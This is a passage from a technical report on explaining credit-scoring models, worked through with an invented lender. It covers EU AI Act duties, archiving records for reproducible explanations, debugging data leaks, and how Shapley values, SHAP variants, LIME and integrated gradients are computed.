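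An exemption seems reasonable where the gain in accuracy is large, but it would be hard to administer because it is meant for models with only a limited gap in explainability, and supervisors have no accepted way to measure that gap. They can at least measure repeatability, so a bank that wants an exemption should start with that. SR 26-2, which came seven months after the paper, is looser than the paper's proposal because it sets no explainability standards from which a bank would need an exemption.

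### Records for reproducing an old explanation

To test repeatability on past decisions, an auditor needs six items that make it possible to rebuild an explanation exactly as it was. The table uses the example of the refused applicant, whom the lender compared with reference A. It explains the decision with Shapley values, which give 10 points to income, 15 to debt and 10 to the missed payment.

| Item to store | For this applicant | What could go wrong without it |
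|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Income 30, debt 20, one missed payment, and the loan of 8 and card balance of 12 behind the debt figure | If the credit register has since deleted the missed payment, the auditor gets a score of 50 |
| Model version | The formula and the threshold of 50 used that day | A later version without the joint deduction gives a score of 45 |
| Reference input | Reference A: income 40, debt 10, no missed payments | Against reference B, the missed payment comes first instead of debt |
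| Method settings | Shapley values over all six orders of the three features | Adding income, then debt, then the missed payment gives debt 10 points and the missed payment 15 |
| Random seed | Unnecessary here, but essential if the method samples orders at random | A single random order gives debt either 10 or 20 points |
| Output | The score of 35, the refusal, the attribution and the letter | The auditor has nothing to compare the new result with |

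A random seed is the number that starts a computer's sequence of random draws. The same seed may produce different draws in another version of the software, so the lender should record the version number of its explanation library alongside the method settings.

Annex IV covers only part of this list. It requires the provider to document the system as a whole, including software versions and changes to the system, but does not mention reference inputs or seeds. The lender has to add those to its record of each decision.

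A lender also has to decide how long to keep these records. They contain personal data, which the GDPR does not allow a company to keep longer than necessary. But a complaint can take years to resolve, as one did in Austria, and a lender that deletes its records after two years could not then defend or correct its explanation. One practical solution is to set a normal retention period and suspend deletion when someone files a complaint.

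### Matching explanation methods to the AI Act

Providers also have to choose an explanation method. Sovrano and colleagues compared ten that work with any type of model and scored them against the Act's explanation duties. They selected methods that at least ten of 30 surveys of the field cited.

They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, which belong to three categories:

- Faithfulness: whether the explanation leaves out features that had no influence, includes those that did, and covers the model's full reasoning.
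- Robustness: whether it stays stable under small changes and resists deliberate manipulation.
- Complexity: whether it is short, and whether it is detailed.

The legal expert then judged which properties each provision requires. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. The score for a category is the weighted average of its ratings, each divided by 5, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the category scores. A method scores zero if it cannot provide the type of explanation a provision requires. For example, methods that explain only single decisions score zero for Annex IV, which requires global documentation.

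Anchors, a method that looks for a short if-then rule that nearly always leads to the same output, scores 0.68 for the right to an explanation in Article 86. This is the average of its scores for robustness, faithfulness and complexity. Anchors has ratings of 1 for stability (mandatory) and 3 for resistance to manipulation (partly required), so its robustness score is (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) ÷ 1.5 = 0.33. Its faithfulness score is 0.70, and its complexity score is 1.00 because its rules are short.

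SHAP ranked first for every provision, scoring 0.80 for Article 86, 0.84 for Articles 13 and 14, and 0.76 for Article 11 with Annex IV. The team suggests using SHAP, or a related method that produces rules, as the main evidence in the technical file and then condensing the results into a simpler tree or set of rules.

These scores are expert judgements. The team asked ChatGPT for first estimates, then reviewed them against the literature and changed every one. The ratings compare these ten methods only with each other, and the team warns that a high score does not prove legal compliance. The rankings did not change when the team varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, but that check did not vary the 1–5 ratings.

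Small changes in the ratings can alter the order below first place. Anchors is second for Article 86 with 0.68, but three other methods score 0.67. If the team had rated the brevity of Anchors 4 instead of 5, it would have dropped to fifth. SHAP has a clearer lead, but its top marks for faithfulness assume exact Shapley values. The invented lender can compute those easily for three features, while a lender with hundreds of features will usually have to approximate them.

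### How an engineer traces a leak

When companies were first adopting explanation tools, Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed staff at about thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020). They found that most deployed explanations served engineers who were debugging the model, and few reached the people it affected. A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, found that feature importance and SHAP were the methods British financial firms used most. Half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because these relied on models from other companies.

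Engineers look for leaks, a common fault in which the training data contains information that would not be available when the system makes a real decision. Suppose the lender estimated its formula from old loans, and the extra 10-point deduction came from a leak. Whenever a borrower with a debt over 15 defaulted, an old collections system added the default to the missed-payments field. For those borrowers, the field partly contained the outcome the model was supposed to predict.

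The engineer starts with a global ranking of the features by average attribution size. Missed payments rank higher than the credit staff expected. This is a reason to look further, but it does not prove a fault, since missed payments do help predict default.

Next, the engineer looks for a group whose repayment does not match its scores. Among recently approved borrowers who scored 55, those with a missed payment and a debt over 15 repay as reliably as other borrowers who scored 65. The model apparently scores this group 10 points too low. The comparison can't include refused applicants, because the lender never finds out whether they would have repaid.

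The engineer then examines single cases. An attribution for one of these borrowers correctly shows that the missed payment lowered the score by many points, but it cannot show whether the model should have learned this. The engineer can check that in the original records. In the old loans from which the model learned the deduction, many of the missed payments are dated after the loan was granted.

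Deleting the feature would also remove its legitimate 5 points, so the engineer rebuilds the field to count only payments missed before the application. Re-estimating the formula then eliminates the extra deduction. The refused applicant would now score 45 and still be refused, but someone with an income of 40 and otherwise identical figures would go from 45 to 55 and get the loan.

To retest the model, the engineer takes applications not used in training, selects those with a debt over 15 and no missed payments, and adds one missed payment to each. Each score should now fall by 5 points instead of 15. The engineer also checks that the affected group's scores match its repayment and that no other group has become worse off. The test data must come from the cleaned records, because the old test data contains the same leak and would make the faulty model look more accurate than the repaired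 one.

Finally, the lender can use its stored inputs to find past applicants whom the leak pushed below 50.

### Do attributions reveal planted bugs?

The attributions in this example pointed to a feature worth checking, but it took repayment data and dates to identify the fault. Experiments with planted bugs suggest that this is typical.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained image models with four kinds of bug. For one bug, they placed every bird in the training pictures against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The model learned the backgrounds so well that it correctly classified 97% of test pictures that contained only sky or bamboo. Most of the 15 attribution methods highlighted the background, so they revealed this bug.

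The attributions were much less useful for the others. When the researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, the attributions for those images looked much the same as with correct labels. When they replaced some of a trained model's parameters with random values, several methods produced almost the same attributions as before. An engineer relying on those methods could have approved a broken model. Attributions for images of an unfamiliar kind could also look normal, even though most methods ranked the pixels quite differently than they did for a model trained on such images.

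The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. With one explanation method, Integrated Gradients, the median rating was 3 for both the reliable model and the model that relied on image backgrounds. Participants rejected the other faulty models more firmly, but mainly because they could see that predictions were wrong. Wrong predictions would be harder to spot in lending, where nobody can tell from an application whether the person will repay.

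Professional experience does not prevent people from misunderstanding explanation tools. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 for *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). Participants used SHAP or an interpretable model to look for common problems in data and models. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

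Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues followed their bird and dog experiment with *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), which studies the harder case where the engineer does not know what fault to look for. They trained models to rely on a hospital tag in X-ray images, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Attributions could confirm that a model used the tag or the stripes if the engineer already suspected them and tested images that contained them. Attributions did not reliably expose a signal that nobody suspected, and they detected the blur poorly even when the researchers knew about it.

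The methods also raised false alarms by highlighting the tag in models that did not use it. At a bank, a false alarm like this could lead an engineer to remove a useful feature.

Their second user study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. Without any explanation, people gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 out of 5. With attributions the median was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible false signals. The attributions made people less confident in the model but did not lead them to reject it. The median fell to 2 only when participants received both a warning and a method that tests whether the model uses a concept named in advance.

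Later work is somewhat more hopeful. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation detect unknown false signals, and argues that some may be effective. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) tested the faithfulness of several explanation methods on a model with a planted false signal. The tests correctly predicted which method would help most in finding the signal, so engineers may benefit from running them before choosing a tool. But the researchers knew what the signal was, which makes the result less relevant to unexpected faults.

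Nearly all of this evidence comes from images, and Adebayo and colleagues caution that it may not apply to other kinds of data. A credit model should be easier to inspect in one respect, because its features have names. But the leak in the example was in a feature whose name raised no suspicion. Engineers should use attributions to test a specific suspicion, but they should look for unsuspected faults by comparing predictions with outcomes for each group.

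### From a vague requirement to a testable one

The lender still has to turn these needs into requirements that its developers can build and test. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) cites an analysis which concluded that the AI Act's rules are too abstract to yield specific metrics for explainability. The paper defines an explanation by its target group, context and goal, so a requirement should specify all three.

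Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, offer a guideline for writing explainability requirements. They collected possible quality criteria from the literature and interviews, asked 20 practitioners to rate them and selected ten. Among other things, a requirement should have only one interpretation, cover a single aspect and include a measurable criterion. It should also state who or what acts, what triggers the action, what the system does and what should result.

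A first draft for the lender might read: "The system should provide transparent explanations of refusals that auditors can easily reproduce." Developers could not test this. "Transparent" and "easily" have no measurable meaning, nothing indicates when the system should act, and the sentence combines providing an explanation with reproducing it. Following the guideline, the lender could write:

"When an auditor enters the reference number of a refused application, the archive system shall recompute the feature attribution from the stored records. Each feature's recomputed attribution shall match the archived value to within 0.1 points."

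The lender would also define "stored records" as the six items in the table above. To test the requirement, an auditor could draw 100 refusals at random, including some from every model version in the archive. For the refused applicant, the system should return 10 points for income, 15 for debt and 10 for the missed payment, and it would fail the test if it returned 20 for debt.

A system could pass this test by reproducing a wrong explanation perfectly, so the lender needs a separate requirement for faithfulness. Similarly, Obaidi and colleagues left correctness out of their ten criteria because nobody can judge from a requirement's wording alone whether it meets the reader's actual need.

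There is little evidence so far that the guideline improves requirements. In a study with six practitioners, a writing tool based on a language model reduced the average time per requirement from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds. Eighteen developers then found no significant difference in quality. But the participants used the guideline in both conditions, so the study tested only the tool. They also wrote the manual versions first, so practice may explain part of the time saved. The guideline is still useful as a checklist, since it takes little effort to apply and catches words like "easily".

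### Requirements for the four audiences

The table applies the same approach to everyone who needs an explanation from the invented lender. The applicant's deadlines come from the law, but the other figures are starting points that the lender should adjust after a trial.

| | Applicant | Auditor | Engineer | Loan officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the refusal wrong, and what would change it? | Does the system treat similar people alike, and did the lender use the approved version? | Has the model learned something it should not have? | Should the 35 stand or go to review? |
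| Scope | One decision | The whole model, groups of applicants and a sample of decisions | The whole model, then failing groups, then single cases | One decision |
| Granularity | Two or three main reasons with the applicant's own figures, and one realistic change | Every feature, the threshold and the full records | Every feature, joint effects and the original data | The one or two facts to check first |
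| Deadline | One month from a request under the GDPR; 30 days from a complete application in the US | Ten working days | Before each release, and within a day of a suspected fault | A few seconds, during the call |
| Tolerated instability | The main reasons stay the same if the data and model do | At most 0.1 points when recomputed from the records | Small differences between runs, if the suspected fault appears each time | The first fact to check stays the same when the screen reloads |
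| Acceptance test | At least eight of ten test readers find a wrongly recorded payment | All 100 randomly chosen refusals can be reproduced | The method finds a planted leak and raises no alarm on a clean model | Officers send more wrong refusals to review, without sending more correct ones |

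## How feature attributions are computed

The lender's archive holds the refused applicant's Shapley values, which are 10 points for income, 15 for debt and 10 for the missed payment. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the formula behind them in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint project among the people who worked on it. When analysts apply the formula to a model, it divides the score among the features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses it as the basis for SHAP.

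### Shapley values for the refused applicant

The calculation starts from reference A, the average applicant with a score of 70. The analyst replaces A's values with the refused applicant's, one feature at a time, and notes how much the score changes at each step. The order matters because the joint 10-point deduction counts toward whichever of debt and the missed payment the analyst changes second.

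| Order of replacement | Income | Debt | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, missed payment | −10 | −10 | −15 |
| Income, missed payment, debt | −10 | −20 | −5 |
| Debt, income, missed payment | −10 | −10 | −15 |
| Debt, missed payment, income | −10 | −10 | −15 |
| Missed payment, income, debt | −10 | −20 | −5 |
| Missed payment, debt, income | −10 | −20 | −5 |
| Average | −10 | −15 | −10 |

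The averages add up to −35, which is the difference between 35 and 70. The general formula expresses the same average as a sum over sets of features:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, and n is the number of features. S ranges over every set of features without i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in it. v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and all others have the reference's. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Debt comes first in a third of the orders, second in a third (a sixth for each feature that can precede it), and last in a third. Its attribution is therefore ⅓ × (−10) + ⅙ × (−10) + ⅙ × (−20) + ⅓ × (−20) = −15.

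Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, list four properties, or axioms, that only this formula satisfies:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the whole difference in score.
- Symmetry: two features that contribute equally to every combination get the same attribution.
- Dummy: a feature that changes nothing in any combination gets zero.
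- Linearity: if a score is the sum of two parts, a feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions for the parts.

The axioms also allow a shorter calculation. By linearity, the analyst can treat the 10-point deduction separately from the rest of the formula, which subtracts 10 points for income, 10 for debt and 5 for the missed payment. Debt and the missed payment affect the deduction in the same way, so by symmetry each accounts for 5 of its 10 points.

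The uniqueness proof takes v(S) as given and does not cover how to obtain it from a model. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares several ways of doing so. All of them produce genuine Shapley values, yet the attributions differ greatly, and the paper concludes that this makes the uniqueness result meaningless for explaining models. That seems fair, since an auditor learns little from hearing that a lender uses Shapley values unless the lender also says what it compares applicants with and how it removes a feature.

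### Comparing the applicant with different references

The choice of reference can change the main reason, as the two comparisons in the American credit rules showed. Against reference B, the attributions are −5 for income, −2 for debt and −15 for the missed payment, which add up to 35 − 57 = −22. The missed payment replaces debt as the main reason, even though the model and applicant are the same. These attributions don't depend on the order, because B's debt is already over 15.

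Comparing the applicant with reference A, the average applicant, shows why the score is so far below average. Much of the gap comes from debt, because the average applicant owes half as much. Comparing the applicant with reference B shows what separates them from someone who only just got the loan and owes nearly the same amount. A refused applicant is more likely to want the second explanation, so B suits the letter better. An auditor comparing thousands of refusals needs the same reference for all of them, and the average applicant is a sensible choice.

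Some software uses zero as the reference value for every feature, which can give strange results. Somebody with no income, no debt and no missed payments would score 40. Against that reference, the applicant's income contributes +30, debt −25 and the missed payment −10. A letter based on these numbers would describe the applicant's below-average income as a major strength. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 24 algorithms, gives an example in which, for the same model and person, the attribution for being male is 0 if the data codes men as 0 and −10 if it codes them as 1.

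*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) argues that the model's average output is a more intuitive baseline than a single case, which can be arbitrary. The analyst calculates this average over a set of background data, such as a few hundred past applicants. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that attributions against such a set equal the average of the attributions against each row.

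Averaging the rows first is a shortcut that can change the attributions. Suppose the background data consists only of A and B. The average of their attributions is −7.5 for income, −8.5 for debt and −12.5 for the missed payment. If the lender merges A and B into one reference with an income of 37.5 and a debt of 14, the attributions are −7.5, −11 and −10. Both sets add up to −28.5, but debt replaces the missed payment as the main reason, because 14 is below the point where the deduction starts. The shortcut doesn't change the attributions for linear models, which have no such joint effects.

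### Ways to remove a feature

To calculate v(S), the analyst has to decide what the model receives for the features outside S, since most models cannot score a case with blanks. There are three common solutions:

- A fixed reference supplies the missing values, as A and B did above.
- Each row of the background data supplies them in turn, and the analyst averages the resulting scores. This treats the missing features as independent of the ones the applicant keeps. Researchers call the results marginal or interventional Shapley values.
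- The missing values come from a conditional distribution, meaning only from people who resemble the applicant on the features in S. Researchers call the results conditional or observational Shapley values.

The last two versions agree if the features are independent of each other. If the features are correlated, the conditional version can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows this with two yes-or-no features that always have the same value, where the model uses only one of them.

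The invented lender could have the same problem. Suppose it sends a reminder letter to everyone who misses a payment and nobody else. It records the letters, but its formula doesn't use them. Everyone in the background data has an income of 30 and a debt of 20. Half of them missed one payment and score 35, while the others score 50, so the average score is 42.5.

| Way of removing a feature | Comparison score | Missed payment | Letter |
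|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference with a clean record and no letter | 50 | −15 | 0 |
| Background data, treated as independent | 42.5 | −7.5 | 0 |
| Conditional distribution | 42.5 | −3.75 | −3.75 |

In the conditional version, learning that somebody received a letter lowers their expected score from 42.5 to 35, just as learning about the missed payment does, so the two features share the credit equally. The other versions correctly give the letter no credit, but they rely on scoring people who cannot exist, such as someone who missed a payment and received no letter. An opaque model may behave erratically on such cases because its training data contained none.

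Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional distribution but suggested treating features as independent to make the calculation manageable. Aas and colleagues object that features are rarely independent and that ignoring this can produce very wrong explanations, so they developed better estimates of the conditional version. Janzing and colleagues think such improvements are a mistake because an attribution should describe what happens when somebody changes one input to the model, which leaves the other inputs unchanged.

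The term "interventional" can mislead. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out that it refers to interventions on the algorithm's inputs that ignore causal relations between the features in the real world. An attribution of −10 for income therefore does not mean that a higher income would make the applicant more likely to repay.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between interventional and conditional attributions depends on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending site LendingClub and ranked each applicant's features by both versions. They then set the features to their average values one by one, in order of rank. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking, but this result was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model an interventional attribution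 measures almost exactly this change. The conditional version did better when the goal was to learn about the world rather than the model. In a simulation where patients' response to a drug depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the conditional ranking found more of the 40.

For a refusal letter, the interventional version or a fixed reference is the right choice. If an American lender gave the reminder letter as a principal reason, it would be naming a factor it never scored, which Regulation B does not allow. An auditor might still want the conditional version to check whether a model relies indirectly on a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity, through correlated features. The result needs careful wording, because Sundararajan and Najmi warn that readers could wrongly conclude that the model uses the characteristic itself.

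The conditional version is also hard to estimate. If the average score were 70 and no past applicant shared any of the refused applicant's exact values, every set of matching people would contain only the applicant. Whichever feature came first would then account for the whole gap of 35 points, and each feature would get −11.7. Analysts avoid this by accepting near matches or by modelling the distribution, but they must then decide how close a match has to be or which model to trust.

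### Sampling orders and KernelSHAP

Three features have eight combinations, but each additional feature doubles the number, so 20 features have more than a million. Lenders whose models use many features therefore estimate Shapley values or use a method designed for their type of model.

The simplest estimate uses a random sample of the orders. The computer draws a random order and a row of background data, switches the features to the applicant's values in that order, and records each change in the score. It repeats this many times and averages the changes for each feature. With 20 features, 100 orders require about 2,100 scores. It also helps to run each order backwards. In the running example, any order and its reverse average to exactly −10, −15 and −10 against reference A, because debt comes before the missed payment in one and after it in the other. This pairing gives exact values only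 if no more than two features interact at a time.

KernelSHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee, fits a linear model to the scores of mixed cases. It has four steps:

1. Draw mixed cases, with some features from the applicant and the rest from the background data.
2. Score each mix, averaging over the background rows.
3. Give each mix the weight (n − 1) ÷ [C × s × (n − s)], where s is the number of features from the applicant and C is the number of different sets of that size.
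4. Find one number per feature so that the average background score, plus the numbers for the features taken from the applicant, comes as close as possible to the score of each mix. The case with no features from the applicant and the case with all of them must fit exactly.

If the computer uses every possible mix, the fitted numbers are the exact Shapley values. With ten features, a mix that takes one feature from the applicant gets 70 times the weight of a mix that takes five. With three features, all six mixes get the same weight.

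Against reference A, the fit again gives −10, −15 and −10. It reproduces two of the six mixes exactly and predicts the other four 5 points too low. For example, someone with the applicant's debt who otherwise matches A scores 60, but the fit predicts 55. Even unlimited computing time would not remove these errors, because three separate numbers cannot represent a deduction that depends on two features together.

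### The two variants of TreeSHAP

Many lenders use ensembles of decision trees, which add up the outputs of hundreds of small trees. TreeSHAP calculates attributions for these models from the structure of the trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) presents TreeSHAP as an improvement on the earlier Saabas method, which could lower a feature's attribution when the model was changed to rely on that feature more.

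The interventional variant compares the applicant with each background row. Every path through a tree ends in a leaf, which holds an output value. For each leaf, the algorithm finds which conditions on the path only the applicant meets and which only the background row meets. A mixed case, which takes some features from the applicant and the rest from the background row, reaches the leaf only if each feature in these conditions comes from whichever of the two meets the condition. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains that this all-or-nothing pattern lets the algorithm avoid going through every combination of features.

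For example, a leaf might deduct 10 points when the debt is over 15 and there is a missed payment. The applicant meets both conditions and reference A meets neither, so debt and the missed payment get −5 each. Reference B meets only the debt condition, so the missed payment gets the full −10. For a given set of background rows, the result is computed exactly, without random sampling.

The path-dependent variant needs no background data. Where a tree splits on a missing feature, this variant follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases went each way. It is fast, and the popular libraries XGBoost and LightGBM use it, according to *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024). But its results depend on how the tree is built. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues at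 the lender Discover, 2023) gives two trees that compute the same function but for which this variant ranks the features differently.

The joint deduction shows how this can happen. Suppose the training data contains 100 people: 40 with a debt over 15 and a missed payment, 10 with only the high debt, 10 with only the missed payment, and 40 with neither. One tree checks debt first, and checks for missed payments only if the debt is high. The other tree checks for missed payments first, and checks debt only if there is one. Both deduct 10 points from the same 40 people, so the average deduction is 4 points, and the refused applicant loses 6 more than average.

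In the tree that asks about debt first, knowing only the applicant's debt raises the expected deduction from 4 to 8, since 40 of the 50 people with high debts missed a payment. Knowing only about the missed payment raises it from 4 to 5, because the algorithm still sends half the weight down each debt branch. Averaging over both orders gives debt −4.5 and the missed payment −1.5. In the other tree, debt gets −1.5 and the missed payment −4.5. The interventional variant gives each feature −3 in both trees.

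Liu and colleagues prove that the path-dependent values can stay wrong even with unlimited data if the features are correlated. A lender that has to give principal reasons should therefore use the interventional variant. This variant needs more computation as the number of background rows grows. Liu and colleagues report that the usual software bases its estimates on at most 100 of these rows, so the lender should choose them carefully.

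### LIME

LIME explains a decision through the coefficients of a linear model fitted to the scores of altered copies of the applicant's data. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The fit minimises the weighted squared error plus a complexity penalty that keeps the number of features small.

The result depends on what counts as nearby. When the altered copies of the refused applicant had debts between 18 and 22, each thousand of debt cost one point. Suppose the analyst instead varies the debt from 12 to 28 in steps of 2 and weights all copies equally. The score drops by 12 points between 14 and 16 and by 2 points at every other step. The best-fitting straight line falls by about 1.6 points per thousand, which is not the true slope anywhere. The wider range includes the deduction, but the line spreads it over debts where it makes no difference.

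Lundberg and Lee showed that KernelSHAP is LIME with particular weights and no penalty. LIME's usual settings, which its developers chose by rule of thumb, do not produce Shapley values, and the resulting attributions need not add up to the difference in score. According to Aas and colleagues, Shapley values explain how a prediction differs from the average for everyone, while LIME explains how it differs from the average for similar people.

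### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients is a method for neural networks and other models with smooth outputs. A gradient measures how fast the score changes when one input changes slightly. The method moves in a straight line from the reference x′ to the applicant x and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the model, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the applicant. In practice the computer adds up the gradients at a limited number of points. If the model is smooth enough, the attributions add up to the difference in score between the applicant and the reference.

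The lender's formula is not smooth, so the method fails on it. Between reference A and the applicant, the gradient is 1 for income, −1 for debt and −5 for missed payments. Multiplying these by the differences between the two people gives −10, −10 and −5, which add up to −25 instead of −35. The missing 10 points are a deduction that the formula applies in a single jump, which the gradient does not capture. The method fails on decision trees for the same reason.

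A neural network might have learned a smooth version of the deduction, such as 10 × d × m, where d and m rise from 0 to 1 as debt and missed payments go from A's values to the applicant's. At point α on the line between them, d and m both equal α, so the gradient of the deduction with respect to d is 10α. This gradient averages 5 along the line, so each feature gets −5, as with Shapley values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses a similar product to show the effect of the reference. If d is already 1 in the reference, m gets the whole deduction, as the missed payment does against reference B.

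The two methods can give different attributions. If the deduction were 10 × d × m², integrated gradients would attribute two thirds of it to m, while Shapley values would still split it equally between d and m.

### Inputs, access and choices for each method

All of these methods need the applicant's data. The table lists what else they need.

| Method | Other inputs | Access to the model | Assumptions | Choices left to the user |
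|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling orders | A reference or background data | Scores only | Mixed cases are meaningful | Reference, number of orders |
| KernelSHAP | Background data | Scores only | Kept and missing features are independent, in the usual version | Background rows, number of mixes |
| TreeSHAP, interventional | Background data | The full trees | Kept and missing features are independent | Background rows |
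| TreeSHAP, path-dependent | None | The full trees, with training counts at each branch | Those counts describe the missing features well | Few, but the tree's structure affects the result |
| LIME | A rule for making altered copies | Scores only | The model is roughly linear nearby | Range and number of copies, weights, penalty |
| Integrated gradients | A reference | Gradients | The model is smooth along the line | Reference, number of steps |

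Outside auditors who can only send test cases to the model, and lenders that buy their scores, are limited to methods that need only the model's scores.

Users often leave these choices at familiar values. Katakam (2026) says in *AGOP-IxG*, a study from the credit company Credit Karma, that people usually choose attribution methods by convention rather than by measuring their accuracy. Katakam compared a new method with a version of SHAP for neural networks using 200 background rows, LIME using 1,000 altered copies and integrated gradients using 50 steps. These numbers are reasonable starting points, but a lender should check whether its main reasons change when it doubles them. In their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes Shapley values state how they removed features, which background data they used and how they estimated the values.

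### Models whose terms people can read

In some models, a person can look up what each feature contributed. A scorecard is a table that assigns points to ranges of each feature, for example one number of points for a debt under 10 and another for a debt between 10 and 15. The score is the sum. A generalized additive model replaces the table with curves:

score = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(missed payments)

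The lender can plot each curve and read off the applicant's points. In such a model, a feature's Shapley value against a fixed reference is the applicant's points for that feature minus the reference's, regardless of the order in which features are added. The analyst still has to choose a reference but needs no special algorithm.

The hypothetical lender's formula also contains a joint term for debt and missed payments. Some additive models allow terms for pairs of features. One is the explainable boosting machine, which builds its curves from trees that use at most two features each. With such a model, the lender could report the 10 points for combining high debt with a missed payment as a separate item.

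This is more useful than dividing those points between the two features, as Shapley values do. Given a value of −15 for debt, the applicant might expect to gain 15 points by reducing the debt to A's level of 10, but would actually gain 20, because the whole deduction would disappear. Liu and colleagues make the same criticism of SHAP and recommend reporting joint effects separately. For a model with many features, the full list of joint effects would be far too long, so their advice is most practical where few features interact.

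The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop using post-hoc explanations. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* quotes her objection that they can be "misleading and often wrong", and adds that doing without them is often possible because many different models fit the same data about equally well. The running example partly supports her, because even exact Shapley values misstate what the applicant would gain by reducing the debt, while a list of the formula's terms does not.

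The main reply is that complex models are often the most accurate. Lundberg and Lee wrote this about large modern datasets, and Aas and colleagues about many applications, including credit scoring. If a complex model identifies more of the people who will repay a loan, a lender using a readable model would refuse some of them, and a clear explanation would do little to make up for the refusal.

Some feature attributions can be computed exactly. Chen and colleagues note in their 2022 survey that interventional TreeSHAP has neither bias nor random error for a given set of background rows. For CatBoost, a library whose trees apply the same split throughout each level, Filom and colleagues derive a formula that calculates attributions from the model's parameters, without background data. They note that such trees can still predict competitively. But even an exact attribution can provide little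 information about how the model treats other cases, as the proof about unrestricted decision trees showed.

When two features are strongly correlated, a linear model can divide the weight between them in several ways that predict equally well, as the 2022 survey also notes. The lender could train its scorecard twice and find that income gets most of the weight in one version and savings in the other. Although both versions would be easy to read, the lender couldn't tell from them which feature matters more for repayment.

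A complex model does not guarantee better predictions. To compare attribution methods, Katakam's study trained a neural network on a widely used dataset of 30,000 credit card customers. The network correctly predicted whether a customer would default in 77.4% of test cases. About 22% of the customers in the dataset defaulted, so predicting that nobody would default would have been right about 78% of the time. A lender who gave up a readable scorecard for this network would have gained nothing on this measure. However, the study did not aim to build the best possible model, and lenders care more about ranking borrowers by risk than about this kind of accuracy.

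A lender with a modest number of named features should therefore have to justify using a complex model. The lender can train both an additive model with a few joint terms and a tree ensemble, set them to approve the same share of applicants, and compare defaults on later loans. If the ensemble prevents enough defaults to justify its use, interventional TreeSHAP with a documented reference is the best of these methods for explaining its scores.

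## Choosing the level of detail

A lender that trusts its attributions still has to choose how detailed to make them. It can decide how many cases an explanation covers separately from how finely the explanation divides the inputs. For example, it can give an auditor the attributions for every input column across a subgroup of applicants, and give a refused applicant three phrases about that one decision.

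### What a global average hides

Suppose half of all applicants have an income of 30 and half have 50. Compared with reference A, income contributes −10 for the first half and +10 for the second, so its average contribution is zero even though it changes every applicant's score by 10 points.

It is more serious for effects to cancel out in an average when the same change helps one group and harms another. *fmeffects* (2023), a paper on a software package, describes a model in which the effect of a one-degree rise in temperature on the prediction ranged from −20 at the lower quartile to 108 at the upper quartile. An average would not show that the prediction fell in at least a quarter of the cases.

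Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, built such a reversal into simulated credit records, using the effect of utilisation, the share of available credit that a borrower uses. Higher utilisation always raises the risk of default for people with a long credit history, but for people with a very new file and no serious late payments, it lowers the risk until utilisation reaches about 40%. A lender that relied on the average effect for all borrowers would misjudge the second group.

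This loss of information is called aggregation bias. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) warn in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* that it can hide a bias the model learned from its data, even when explanations of single cases would reveal that bias.

According to *Regional Explanations* (2026), one can interpret global Shapley values as percentages of the variance in a model's output, but the meaning of local ones is less clear. Debt accounts for 15 of the 35 points between the applicant and reference A, or 43%. It would account for 500% of the difference from a reference with zero for every feature, because income offsets most of the points lost. A lender should therefore report local attributions in points.

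### Finding useful subgroups

An analyst can often avoid a misleading average by dividing the cases into a few groups. For example, suppose four applicants have debts of 8, 12, 18 and 22, and a first missed payment lowers their scores by 5, 5, 15 and 15 points. The average drop is 10 points, which is too high or too low by 5 points for each applicant.

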